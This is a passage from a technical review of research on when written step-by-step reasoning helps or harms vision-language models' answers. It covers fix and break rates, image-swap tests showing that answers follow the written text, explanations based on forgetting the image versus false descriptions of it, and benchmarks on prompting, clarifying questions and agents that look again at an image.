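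*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller gains on tasks that are hard to put into words. Its 85 questions include following a tangled rope past labelled points and counting patches with a particular irregular outline. The researchers chose arbitrary shapes and positions so that no short description would contain the answer. GPT-5.5 solved 2 of the 85 with no reasoning effort and 9 at the highest setting, and Claude Fable 5 did not improve with more effort. Three people averaged 96.1%.

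The following table shows results from several generations of models and the fix and break rates consistent with their scores. For GPT-5.5, the two conditions are no effort and the highest effort.

| Model and test | Before | After | Possible fix rate | Possible break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B, MME-CoT perception | 64.2% | 57.3% | 0% to 100% | 11% to 67% |
| GPT-4o, MME-CoT reasoning | 35.5% | 40.6% | 8% to 63% | 0% to 100% |
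| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 13 spatial benchmarks | 62.7% | 59.7% | 0% to 100% | 5% to 64% |
| Five models, location of an absent lookalike | 60.9% | 40.2% | 0% to 100% | 34% to 98% |
| GPT-5.5, rope-following and similar tasks | 2.4% | 10.6% | 8% to 11% | 0% to 100% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, games and real scenes | 28.3% | 69.8% | 58% to 97% | 0% to 100% |

One recent OpenAI model therefore has a fix rate of at most 11%, and another has a fix rate of at least 58%. The tasks differ far more than the models do. A fix rate measured on one kind of visual question is very weak evidence of the fix rate on another kind.

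### Training a model to decide when to reason

If reasoning helps on some questions and harms on others, a model might learn when to use it. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkWise*, trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion parameters to adjust how much they write. During training, the model answers each question several times. The system measures how much attention the early part of each reply gives to the image and compares it with the other replies to the same question. It then gives a reward for correctness and a smaller one for length:

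| Attention to the image | Answer | Effect of the length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Right | Favours shorter replies |
| Sufficient | Wrong | Favours longer replies, especially on hard questions |
| Low | Right | Penalises longer replies, especially on hard questions |
| Low | Wrong | None |

The idea is that more thinking is worthwhile only if the model has attended to the image and still answered wrongly. Another small reward favours correct answers produced with high attention to the image. Attention is a rough guide, since a model can attend to an object and still misread it.

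The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 58.8% across eight benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for the same model trained by a standard method that rewards only correct answers. The largest gain over standard training was in counting, from 84.5% to 92.7%. The original model scored 52.9% on counting, so standard training accounts for most of the total improvement.

Rewarding attention to the image seems to have improved accuracy more than rewarding length did. The length reward mainly made the replies shorter, and removing it lowered average accuracy by only about 0.9 points at both model sizes. Removing the reward for attention to the image lowered it by 3.0 points for the larger model and 4.3 for the smaller one.

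Zhou and colleagues also report that models trained to write very long chains of thought did worse on average. On the counting questions, ReVisual-R1 wrote about seven times as much as ThinkWise and scored 67.2%. These models had different training, so length may not be the cause. Some of the comparison scores also look like formatting failures. RLCS, another rival method, scored 3.6% on the MathVerse mathematics questions with a 7-billion-parameter model but 28.0% with a 3-billion-parameter model. None of the comparisons includes a direct-answer prompt, so they show which training works better but not which questions the models should have answered without step-by-step reasoning.

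## Why does writing out the steps spoil some right answers?

A model sometimes answers correctly when it responds immediately but wrongly after writing out its reasoning, even though the same image is still in its input. Researchers offer two main explanations. The model may use the image less as its text grows, or it may write something false about the image and then base its answer on that mistake.

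*Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, published in November 2026, tests both explanations. Its author, Chenhao Zhang, gave 15 open models and six closed ones two-choice questions, mostly about which of two things is closer, in front or to the left. The results favour the second explanation, at least for short reasoning. The seven open models Zhang studied most closely, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, wrote between 51 and 218 tokens on average.

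### Reading the answer after each sentence

Zhang gets an answer at any point by appending "Answer: (" and checking which of the two option letters has the higher probability. Doing this right after the question gives the direct answer. In the step-by-step condition, the model first continues from "Let's think step by step." and Zhang does the same check at the end. The model always picks the most likely token, so random sampling doesn't cause any difference between the two answers.

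Zhang then repeats this measurement after each sentence of the reasoning to show where a right answer turned wrong. The probability of the correct option still averaged 0.73 two or three sentences before it fell below one half and stayed there. Across the seven models, 69% to 89% of these falls came at a sentence that stated a spatial relation.

Zhang chose cases that ended wrong, so the probability of the right answer had to fall somewhere, and the fall itself proves nothing. The content of the sentence where it fell is better evidence. On one set of drawn scenes, two AI judges that could see the images found that 88% of these sentences contradicted the picture, compared with 9% of sentences at similar positions in reasoning that stayed right.

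### What the model wrote before a loss or a rescue

Zhang ran the seven models on three sets of drawn scenes with overlapping shapes, which gave 19,817 pairs of answers. Reasoning broke 3,014 right answers and fixed 2,502 wrong ones. Given the models' direct accuracies, that is a break rate of about 23% and a fix rate of about 38%, although overall accuracy fell only from about 67% to 64%. Two AI judges then read the text without the images and identified the last relation before the conclusion:

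| Last relation written | Losses (right to wrong) | Rescues (wrong to right) |
|---|---|---|
| False | 57% | 9% |
| True | 24% | 75% |
| None | 20% | 16% |

The most common false relation was about which shape overlapped the other. Qwen3-VL-8B was right both times when it answered directly about two pictures that differed only in which shape was in front. When it wrote out its steps, it described the hexagon in the question as on top in both pictures and answered yes to both. About 70% of the false relations matched the question in this way, by placing the shape being asked about in front.

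When a model wrote a true relation but still chose the wrong option, the question usually stated the relation in reverse. For example, a model might write "F is in front of K" and then answer no to "Is K behind F?". After writing a true relation, the models answered 29.5% of reversed questions wrong, compared with 2.4% of questions that used the same wording as the relation. Errors on reversed questions accounted for most of the right answers that Molmo-7B-D lost when it wrote out the steps.

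When there are only two options, a model that states a false relation and then makes this kind of slip gets the right answer, which may explain some of the 9% of rescues in the table. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) also describes reasoning that misreports an image but ends in the right answer.

Writing out the steps also fixed some answers by weakening a shortcut. When answering directly, several models tended to treat whatever was lower in the picture as closer. Four of the seven named the lower shape on 85% to 96% of questions in a set where that rule was right only half the time. Writing out the steps weakened this shortcut in all 13 open models that Zhang tested for it, and InternVL3-8B gained 4.8 points on that set. The same model lost 23.9 points on another set, where the front shape was always the larger one and size alone was enough to answer correctly. Zhang suggests that writing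 out the steps had weakened the model's reliance on a useful cue.

### Changing the image but keeping the text

A wrong statement followed by a wrong answer does not show that the first caused the second. The model might have misread the image both times. Zhang separated the two by changing the image after the model had finished writing:

1. The model reasons about the original image.
2. Zhang deletes the concluding sentence, which states the answer.
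3. Zhang gives the model the remaining text twice, once with the original image and once with a twin in which the correct answer is reversed, and reads off an answer each time.

If x is the correct answer for the original image, the image effect is:

E = P(answer is x, given the original) − P(answer is x, given the twin)

An effect of 100 points means that the answer always follows the image, and zero means that the image makes no difference.

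| Model and images | Image effect, direct answer | Image effect, reasoning already written |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-D, drawn shapes | 76.5 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, drawn shapes | 62.3 | 8.4 |
| InternVL3-8B, drawn shapes | 26.8 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, drawn shapes | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Seven models, mirrored photographs | 69.6 | 3.4 |
| Seven models, cut-out objects on photographs | 20.5 | 3.0 |

Once the reasoning was in place, the image's effect on the seven models' answers about drawn shapes was only 2.0 to 8.9 points. This is weak evidence for some models, because their direct answers hardly depended on the image either. The mirrored photographs are stronger evidence. Mirroring swaps left and right, and it moved every model's direct answers by at least 48 points, but moved their answers by at most 11 points once the reasoning was in place. The models had written 125 false relations about these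 photographs, and the image did not lead them to correct any.

Some of the text still hinted at a conclusion after Zhang removed the last sentence. A stricter rule that also removed those hints raised the image effect for Molmo-7B-D to 15.9 points. For the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, the effect rose from 0.1 to 24.2 points, still far below the 92.8 points for that model's direct answers.

A model's reliance on its own written steps is generally sensible, but the swap deliberately makes those steps wrong. The result therefore shows that the answers depended on the text, but not how often the text is wrong in ordinary use. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) found a similar dependence in models whose chains of thought include visual steps as well as text. Altering the text changed the answers considerably, while altering the visual steps barely changed them.

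### Do the written steps cause the answer?

Zhang also changed the text and kept the image. Zhang put the true relation in the first sentence that said which shape was in front, then let the model write the rest. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 84.1% on these questions when it answered directly, 68.5% with its own reasoning, and 98.4% with the corrected sentence. Five of the six models tested scored 14 to 35 points higher with the corrected sentence than when they answered directly. The sixth, Molmo-7B-D, scored 12 points lower, mainly because it still got the reversed questions wrong.

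The corrected sentence nearly states the answer, so these gains don't measure what reasoning could achieve unaided. They do show that the model's early text changes its answer. Qwen3-VL-32B reached 99.2% accuracy when a true first relation was inserted and 17.6% when a false one was.

Replacing the first relation with a neutral sentence barely helped, because the models made new mistakes later at a similar rate. Correcting the relation but keeping the rest of the old text also did little. The models then correctly answered at most 16.5% of the questions where reasoning had spoiled a right answer. The first relation seems to matter mainly because the models base their later sentences on it.

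Zhang also blocked the connections that let the models use parts of their input. Blocking the text's access to the image changed 27% to 54% of direct answers, but only 2% to 9% of answers given after written reasoning. Blocking access to the last written relation changed 10% to 24% of the answers given after written reasoning.

This is strong evidence that the written steps help cause the answer in short spatial reasoning, but it doesn't show that they include everything that influenced the model. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removed one object at a time from photographs and checked whether eight open models mentioned it. Removing an object sometimes shifted the answer a great deal even though the model's reasoning never mentioned that object. However, the models wrote new reasoning for each edited photograph, so the removal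 may have changed other parts of that reasoning. The failure to mention the object therefore can't, on its own, show that the image influenced the answer without going through the text.

### When the written relation beats the direct answer

If the answer usually follows the written relation, the effect of reasoning depends largely on whether that relation is more accurate than the direct answer. Let w be the share of written relations that are true, t the share of true relations that the answer follows, and u the share of false relations that it follows. With two options, going against a false relation gives the right answer, so accuracy after reasoning is:

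c = wt + (1 − w)(1 − u)

Subtracting the direct accuracy a and rearranging gives:

c − a = (w − a) + [(1 − w)(1 − u) − w(1 − t)]

The first term is what the model gains or loses by writing a relation instead of answering directly, and the bracketed part is what it gains or loses by using that relation to choose an option.

| Model and questions | Direct accuracy | Written relations that are true | Change from writing | Change at the answer step | Overall change |
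|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, front shape always larger | 83.0% | 61.5% | −21.5 | +0.7 | −20.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, balanced cues | 96.3% | 90.6% | −5.7 | −0.1 | −6.0 |
| Molmo-7B-D, balanced cues | 88.1% | 93.0% | +5.0 | −17.4 | −13.1 |
| InternVL3-8B, balanced cues | 64.5% | 76.9% | +12.4 | −6.3 | +4.8 |

The first four columns of figures cover only answers with a written relation, so the two changes do not add up exactly to the overall change. Molmo-7B-D's descriptions of the scenes were more accurate than its direct answers, but it lost all of that gain when it turned the descriptions into yes-or-no answers.

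For depth questions about photographs, the first term alone predicted the change in accuracy to within 1.3 points on average across 13 combinations of model and benchmark. In 11 of them, the written relation was less accurate than the direct answer. The close fit partly follows from arithmetic, because the final answers nearly always matched the text. Still, it suggests that the loss in these cases occurred when the model described the image, before it chose an option.

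This also explains why it is hard to prevent the breaks without losing the fixes. Zhang tried a filter that made the model rewrite any sentence that moved it away from its direct answer. The filter had no access to the correct answer, so it could not distinguish changes that fixed an answer from changes that broke one. Where reasoning had done significant harm, the filter scored 10 to 22 points higher than ordinary step-by-step prompting. But it also lost 59% to 96% of the fixes and never significantly beat direct answers.

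### Frontier models

Reasoning did not significantly lower the accuracy of any of the six closed models. Five of them got almost everything right on the basic overlap questions, so Zhang made a harder set with thin overlaps, low contrast and blur. Some models changed many of their answers on the harder set when they reasoned. HY4, for example, got 58 of the 561 questions wrong that it had answered correctly without reasoning, and corrected 68 others, but its written relations were about as accurate as its direct answers.

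Many of the closed models' "direct" answers came after hidden reasoning, so this comparison isolates the effect of reasoning less cleanly than the one for open models. Two of the six closed models, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, could answer without reasoning. For these two, visible and hidden reasoning together made no significant difference compared with answering without reasoning.

The image swap divided the models more sharply. Zhang supplied each model's earlier reasoning without its conclusion and asked for an option letter in a new turn:

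| Model | Image effect, direct answer | Image effect, reasoning already written |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 93.3 | 92.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 62.0 | 1.3 |
| HY4 | 18.0 | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 14.0 | 2.7 |

The first three models answered from the image, while the other three answered from their text, as the open models did. Hidden reasoning may explain much of this difference. Zhang had turned reasoning off for the other three. Claude Opus 5.5 reasoned before every answer about a swapped image, and GPT-6 Astra before 145 of 150, while Gemini 4 Argon does not report its reasoning. In the five cases where GPT-6 Astra did not reason, the image did not affect its answers. But on an easier set, it followed the image in all 59 cases without any reasoning.

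Noticing that an image has changed is also easier than noticing one's own mistake. On 17 of the hard questions, Claude Opus 5.5 had written a false relation about the original image. Most of its later answers to those questions contradicted whichever image it was looking at, so looking again did not correct the error.

Open models may learn to check the image if they are trained to. Zhang trained Qwen3-VL-8B to give the correct option letter after reading its own reasoning with the conclusion removed, even when that reasoning was wrong. All 5,040 training examples were drawn scenes, but the image effect on mirrored photographs rose from 1.3 to 90.7 points. On a mixed set of 2,850 spatial questions, the 3-point loss from reasoning almost disappeared. The experiment covered only this model.

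### Does the model lose sight of the image?

Zhang tested the forgetting explanation by replacing the reasoning with equally long neutral text about the history of paper making. If long text alone drew the model away from the image, this filler should lower accuracy as much as the reasoning did. Placed directly before the answer, the filler lowered accuracy by up to 9.3 points, but mainly by changing how strongly the model favored one option letter. Putting the answer in a new turn removed most of that effect, and all eight models tested then scored between 2.3 points below and 0.7 points above their direct-answer accuracy. With real reasoning, the change ranged from a loss of 9.2 points to a gain of 2.5.

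Showing the image again after the reasoning raised accuracy by at most 0.8 points, and showing both the image and the question again raised it by at most 1.5. For short reasoning about spatial relations, the reasoning's length and the image's declining influence therefore explain little of the lost accuracy.

The strongest evidence for forgetting comes from longer reasoning on other tasks. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested three open reasoning models on mathematics, logic and general questions about images. They interrupted each chain of thought at commas, full stops and line breaks and asked for an immediate answer. Accuracy rose during the early steps and then levelled off, but on MMStar and HallusionBench, two benchmarks that depend heavily on visual detail, it fell more than 2 points from its peak.

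Tian and colleagues then had GPT-5 classify the errors of one of these models, Vision-R1, and it attributed 55% to perception and 33% to logic. They report that stopping earlier could have recovered 32% of the perception errors, but elsewhere they say it could have recovered most of them. The two claims would agree if the 32% were a share of all errors.

Both figures overstate how much early stopping helps. They count an error as recoverable if the model gave the right answer at any stopping point, and a model guessing among four options would do that 76% of the time with five stops. The accuracy curve is a fairer measure because it also counts the right answers that stopping early would lose, and it shows a net loss of only a few points.

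To test whether forgetting was the cause, the researchers reinserted the image at four points during the reasoning. This improved accuracy by about 1.5 points over ordinary reasoning. Inserting a sentence such as "I need to see the image" helped less.

This gain is compatible with Zhang's result. Tian and colleagues showed the image again while the model was still writing, so it could change what the model wrote next, whereas Zhang showed it after the text was complete and already contained a false statement. The models and tasks also differed, and a reasoning model working through a geometry problem has more time to drift from the figure. Showing the image again could equally help by making later descriptions more accurate, which would support the false-statement explanation.

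The same paper also trains a model by rewarding it for correctly judging claims about the image at up to 20 points in its reasoning. The resulting model averaged 63.1% on four general benchmarks, compared with 59.9% for the best rival. This result is ambiguous in the same way, because the training could make the model use the image for longer, describe it better, or both.

*Remember-R1* (2026) also attributes errors in long mathematical, logical and spatial reasoning to forgetting. *ReMAP* (2026) measured the image's influence by keeping a model's text fixed and replacing the images with blank or scrambled ones. This changed the most likely next token less often as the reasoning went on. Like the fall in visual reflection that Jin and colleagues measured, this decline is not necessarily harmful.

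Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) help connect the two explanations in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* They made 800 pairs of nearly identical images with different correct answers, mostly for mathematics problems. A model reasoned about one image. The researchers then added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again", switched to the other image and let the model continue. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking scored 88.8% on the second images when it saw them alone, but 34.1% after the switch.

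The same model scored 85.4% when the user asked it to check the image in a new turn. All of its old reasoning was still in the input, so the length of the text had not made the image unusable. The model didn't return to the image while continuing its own reasoning. Models trained to reason lost more points from the switch. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Qwen3-VL lost 48.3 points, and the ordinary version lost 17.9.

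A new turn helped far more here than in Zhang's tests on open models, but two differences made recovery easier. Shi and colleagues let the model write a new reply after looking again, while Zhang asked for an answer letter straight away. They also showed the model a different image, while Zhang reused the one it had already misdescribed. We therefore can't use the 85.4% to estimate how many ordinary errors a second look would repair.

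### Settling on a wrong answer early

Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, examined wrong answers to a wider range of multiple-choice questions, including mathematics and searches for small details. They scored every option for Qwen2.5-VL-7B before it began reasoning and after each quarter of its reasoning. In 33.8% of the errors, the wrong option the model finally chose had the highest score by the halfway point and kept it until the end.

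On average, the correct option started slightly ahead, with a score of 0.285 against 0.268 for the wrong option. After a quarter of the reasoning, the wrong option led by 0.285 to 0.266. These gaps are small, and on many of the questions the two options were probably close from the start.

Pan and colleagues then measured how much the image supported each option by replacing the image with a blank, blurred or unrelated picture and keeping the text the same. During the reasoning, support for the correct option grew from 0.036 to 0.074, and support for the wrong one shrank from 0.026 to 0.015. This fits poorly with a simple version of forgetting, in which the image should matter less by the end. It fits better with the explanation that the image still supports the right answer but the text outweighs it. The pattern is only an average, though. In a related measurement inside the model, the image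 supported the correct option more than the chosen one in 61% of the errors.

The researchers used this to repair answers without changing the reasoning. As the model wrote its final answer, they moved some of its attention from text about the chosen option to the parts of the image most relevant to the question. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.6 points across six models and five benchmarks. In a comparison on multiple-choice questions, the full method gained 3.2 points, while asking for the answer again and moving the attention to random parts of the image each gained 0.4.

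For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the method fixed between 7% and 18% of wrong answers, depending on the benchmark, and broke between 1% and 3% of right ones. On V*, a test of small details, it fixed 8 of 45 wrong answers and broke 2 of 146 right ones. This supports the view that some errors arise when the text outweighs the image at the answer step, but the method left most errors uncorrected. Pan and colleagues describe their measurements of image support as correlational, and they don't expect the method to help when the visual evidence has already been lost.

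### When the detail never reaches the text

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in "Position: Reasoning After Perception Means Reasoning Without Vision" that visual evidence is often lost before the model writes anything. They say the vectors that reach the language model preserve which objects are present better than their exact shapes and positions, and that written reasoning can't restore the missing information.

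Gao and colleagues tested whether current models lose such details, giving 15 models 490 images of hidden words, distorted captchas, colour-blindness patterns and fused Chinese characters. No model got more than 2.5% right on any of the four kinds of image at the first attempt, or more than 5% within 32 attempts. The models date from 2025 or earlier and include Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

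Training pointed to the vision encoder as the main source of difficulty. When the researchers trained only the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model solved 87% to 94% of the images across the three kinds they tested. Training only the language model or only the projector left it below 2%. The untrained projector could evidently pass on the necessary detail once the encoder supplied it, so it was probably not the main obstacle. The gains did not carry over to tasks with a different visual style.

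Losing visual information at this stage can explain why reasoning fails to fix a wrong answer, as with the hard-to-describe shapes on which GPT-5.5 gained so little from extra effort. It can't easily explain why reasoning spoils a right answer. Molmo-7B-D's direct answers changed with the image most of the time, so the information about which shape was in front had reached the language model.

Zhang found further evidence of this in three models by training a simple classifier on their internal activations at the word that stated the relation. Among cases where a model had written the same claim, the classifier identified which shape was really in front with 88% to 93% accuracy. Pushing the activations towards the true relation did not improve the answers overall, so the results show that the information was present but not that the model could use it.

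## Is it the reasoning that repairs the answer, or another kind of help?

Prompts that ask for reasoning often give the model other help as well. The LazyBench prompt, for example, told models which part of the picture to describe before they answered. Other prompts name the problem, invite the model to object, or come with an extra drawing. If the answer then improves, the improvement may come from this help rather than from the reasoning.

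To isolate the reasoning, an experiment needs four conditions: a direct answer, reasoning alone, the extra help alone, and both together. Few studies run all four. What a corrected answer means depends on the help the model received:

| What the prompt adds | Example | What a recovery suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a request to reason | "Think step by step" | Writing the steps was enough | Whether the model had the answer before it wrote them |
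| Information | A drawing of an intermediate stage | The model can finish from that stage | Whether it could get there unaided |
| A pointer to a detail | "Use the letters on the sides" | The model can use the detail | Whether it would have picked it out |
| Room for another kind of answer | "Ask a clarifying question first" | The model can put the problem into words | Whether it can tell a faulty request from a sound one |
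| Another look | Cropping, zooming, more video frames | The evidence was in the original file | Whether it reached the model the first time |

Even a bare request for step-by-step reasoning changes the prompt's wording and the reply's length, so a test of it still needs neutral rewording and filler text as controls.

### Labels on a shape

In *Forgotten Polygons*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2025) tested how well models count the sides of simple shapes. In their best-known result, a change of prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 7% to 93%. The abstract describes the shape as an irregular polygon, but these percentages are for a regular heptagon, which has seven equal sides.

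The researchers had labelled the sides with random letters. The direct prompt just asked how many sides the shape had. The other prompt, which they call visually cued, referred to the letters and asked the model to reason from them. They also tried ordinary step-by-step prompting on shapes without labels, and repeated everything with a 15-sided shape made by putting an arrow on a plus sign. These are GPT-4o's scores:

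| Shape | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Heptagon, no labels | 22% | 41% |
| Heptagon, random letters | 7% | 93% (prompt refers to the letters) |
| 15-sided shape, no labels | 0% | 1% |
| 15-sided shape, random letters | 3% | 96% (prompt refers to the letters) |

The letter labels lowered GPT-4o's direct score on the heptagon from 22% to 7%, so part of the 86-point rise only reverses the harm from the labels. Ordinary step-by-step prompting raised the score by 19 points, which puts its fix rate between 24% and 53%. A repeat run could have had a fix rate of up to 22%. On the 15-sided shape, reasoning without labels hardly helped.

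Rudman and colleagues did not test the labelled shapes with a plain request to reason, or with a prompt that mentioned the letters without asking for reasoning. We therefore can't tell how much of the gain came from mentioning the letters and how much from the reasoning. The labels also make the task easier, because a model that can read and count the letters doesn't need to follow the outline. The 93% score therefore measures letter counting as much as side counting.

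The heptagon results are also hard to interpret because the correct answer is always seven. Most of the open models tended to guess the same number for every shape, so a prompt that only changed this guess to seven would appear to fix their answers. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, Qwen2-VL scored 99% on unlabelled heptagons, up from 0% (or 12%, according to a table in the appendix). It scored 0% on the unlabelled 15-sided shape with the same kind of prompt, so the prompting probably hadn't enabled it to count sides. GPT-4o scored 96% on the labelled 15-sided shape, so it can't have been guessing seven for every shape.

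A model can also get the number right by naming the shape. In a separate test with unlabelled shapes, GPT-4o identified 92% of heptagons but gave the right number of sides for only 58%, so it could name the shape in at least four-fifths of its counting failures. When asked in text alone, it also answered correctly that a heptagon has seven sides. These failures are good candidates for shallow answers, and step-by-step prompting could repair them by getting the model to write "heptagon" first. That would recover information the model already had, but without any counting.

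The effect of pointing to labels is easier to isolate on MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems whose diagrams already have labels. The researchers compared an ordinary request to reason with one that also told the model to start by identifying the shapes, numbers and letters. Across all 13 models, average accuracy was 36.3% with direct answers, 38.2% with the ordinary request and 40.4% with the added guidance. The guidance added 2.2 percentage points, about as much as the 1.9 points from the request to reason, and both gains were much smaller than the gain on the heptagon.

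### Answering from memory

Sometimes a model extracts the right information but doesn't use it in its final answer. Given a heptagon with the letters A to G, LLaVA-OneVision first called it a hexagon. It then listed the letters and counted seven, but still concluded that a hexagon has six sides.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) studied this pull towards familiar facts in *Vision Language Models are Biased*. They made pictures of birds with three legs, an Adidas-like logo with four stripes and flags with an extra stripe, and asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, to count the legs or stripes. The models had answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their accuracy averaged 17%, and 76% of all their answers, or roughly nine in ten of the wrong ones, matched the familiar fact.

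The perfect score on the unaltered pictures confirms that the models had learned facts such as how many legs a chicken has, but it doesn't show that they could count. A model can answer "two" correctly without counting the legs in the picture.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Vo and colleagues blanked out the background of the altered pictures, without asking for extra reasoning or supplying the count. Accuracy rose by 21 points, so the change must have fixed at least about a quarter of the failures. It removed some of the cues that favored the familiar answer, and the models could then report more of what the pictures showed. When a cue was added instead, by putting the subject's name, such as "Adidas", in the picture as a title, accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points.

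On a subset of the questions, average accuracy rose to about 40% as the models used more reasoning tokens, and then declined. This is a correlation, and a model may well write more about the pictures that are hardest for it, so the extra reasoning may not have caused the decline.

### A drawing of the missing step

Some problems are awkward to solve in words. *When Visualizing is the First Step to Reasoning* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MIRA, a benchmark of 546 such problems with hand-drawn pictures of the intermediate steps. In one problem, a model has to imagine the tightest boundary around a set of blue points and another around a set of green points, then count the red points inside both. GPT-5 miscounted when it reasoned in words, but correctly counted four when the researchers gave it a picture with both boundaries drawn in.

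The average scores of 15 closed models were:

| Problems | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Written reasoning and supplied drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 20.6% | 20.7% | 40.0% |
| Geometry | 12.1% | 12.4% | 15.7% |
| Cause and effect | 15.1% | 14.7% | 16.6% |
| Puzzles | 9.5% | 9.1% | 10.5% |
| All | 13.3% | 13.3% | 18.0% |

The last two columns both include a request to reason, so the difference between them is the effect of the drawings. The first two columns are harder to compare, because GPT-5, o3 and several others reason before answering regardless of the prompt. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 do not. Written reasoning lowered GPT-4o's score from 11.2% to 9.0% but raised GPT-4.1's from 11.9% to 14.7%.

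Zhou and colleagues also tried giving the same help in words. For a problem about a billiard ball, the prompt explained that one can reflect the table at each cushion and extend the ball's path as a straight line. Prompts like this, written for each type of problem, raised the average of 13 closed models by only 1.4 points over the general request to reason, so describing the method was evidently not enough.

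A drawing provides part of the solution, which may be the part that the model could not produce itself. GPT-5's corrected answer shows that it can count dots inside a boundary, but its attempt in words suggests that it could not have found the boundary on its own. Even with the drawings, most failures remained. The averages imply a fix rate of at most 21% over the whole benchmark, although in physics it was between 24% and 50%.

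### Room to object

In the experiments so far, each question had a correct answer. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) gave six models 654 instructions that should not be followed as given. One told the model to turn off "the computer" in a room with several. Another asked for the brand of a lipstick on a web page that gave two different brands. Others referred to objects that were not there, or asked for something impossible, such as moving a sofa through a doorway too narrow for it. A reply generally counted as correct if it pointed out the problem.

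Yan and colleagues then varied the prompt in several ways. These are the results for the two strongest models:

| Prompt | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 31.5% | 35.4% |
| Think step by step, then answer | 13.5% | 17.7% |
| Be cautious, even if this means questioning the user | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| You may ask a clarifying question | 32.8% | 58.2% |
| You must ask a clarifying question | 94.6% | 96.3% |
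| Yes/no question about the type of problem | 83.5% | 65.1% |

Step-by-step prompting cut both scores by roughly half or more. Some of this loss comes from the grading. The judge model graded the whole reply when the prompt had the instruction alone, but with step-by-step prompting it graded the reasoning and the final answer separately, and the table gives the score for the final answer. GPT-4o mentioned the problem in its reasoning 40.9% of the time, slightly more often than in its ordinary replies, but then often left it out of the final answer.

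Yan and colleagues read this as suppression, in which the model recognises a problem but goes along with the user. That may be right, but the prompt had GPT-4o write its thoughts and its answer separately, so the model may have left the problem out of its answer because it had already mentioned it. The omission would still matter to a user who sees only the answer.

The yes/no questions gave the models a large hint. For the lipstick page, the models were asked whether the page contained any contradiction. Every item had a problem, so the correct reply was always "no" in categories that asked whether an object was present or a task possible, and always "yes" in those that asked about ambiguity or contradiction. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 96.5% on absent objects and 3.3% on contradictions because it said "no" to about nine questions in ten. o3 scored 96.5% and 75.4% on the same two categories, which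 it could not have done by giving the same reply to every question. However, a model that suspected a problem everywhere would have scored 100%, and the test included no problem-free instructions that would have revealed this.

GPT-4o's results also vary by category. It pointed out 32.4% of the contradictions without being asked but only 28.7% when asked directly, so for contradictions, at least, there is no sign of an ability that asking directly would bring out.

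Requiring a clarifying question gave the highest scores, with a fix rate of at least 92% for o3 and 94% for GPT-4o. These are among the highest fix rates in this field, and the models reached them without any request for reasoning in the prompt. The judge rejected questions that did not reflect the problem, so a model could not reach these rates by asking just any question. Phi-3.5-Vision and LLaVA-NeXT also had to ask a question every time, but scored only 47% and 50%.

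Even so, this benchmark does not penalize a model for always asking, because every instruction had something wrong with it. Telling a model to ask also implies that there is something to ask about. The judge received the instruction and the model's question but not the image, so it could not check that the conflict was real. A model that routinely asked whether the object was there, or which one the user meant, could have earned credit without detecting any problem.

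When asking was optional, GPT-4o asked a question 52% of the time and o3 only 14%, although nearly all of their questions were relevant. The high scores show that both models can usually describe the problem when they are required to look for one. To test whether they can also tell when to look, the researchers would have needed to include instructions with no problem in them and count the unnecessary questions.

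### Another look

The most direct remedy for a missed detail is to let the model look again. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions that people answer easily from a picture or a video, such as whether a car would fit between two others or which team has just won a rugby match. People got 93.1% of the 522 questions right, while the best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6% at its highest reasoning effort.

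More reasoning helped somewhat. Raising the effort setting from lowest to highest increased accuracy by about 11 points for GPT-6 Astra, 6 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Guo and colleagues then ran four models inside coding agents, programs that let a model use tools repeatedly before it answers. The models could crop and enlarge images or extract extra frames from a video. On 388 of the questions, the fix and break rates work out at approximately:

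| Agent and model | Single call | With agent | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 30.8% | 51.3% | 42% | 25% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.2% | 57.7% | 42% | 19% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.4% | 35.8% | 23% | 30% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 54.4% | 59.3% | 30% | 13% |

Repeat runs could account for many of these fixes, and in principle for all of those in the two Codex rows. But they would not explain why fixes outnumbered breaks by about two to one or more in every row, which would rarely happen by chance.

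In Claude Code, the models used 12 to 14 times as many thinking tokens as in a single call, so their large gains could come from either looking again or thinking for longer. GPT-6 Astra in Codex is a better test because it gained 4.9 points while using about 2,000 thinking tokens per question, compared with about 2,900 in single calls over the full benchmark. Longer thinking is therefore unlikely to explain that gain.

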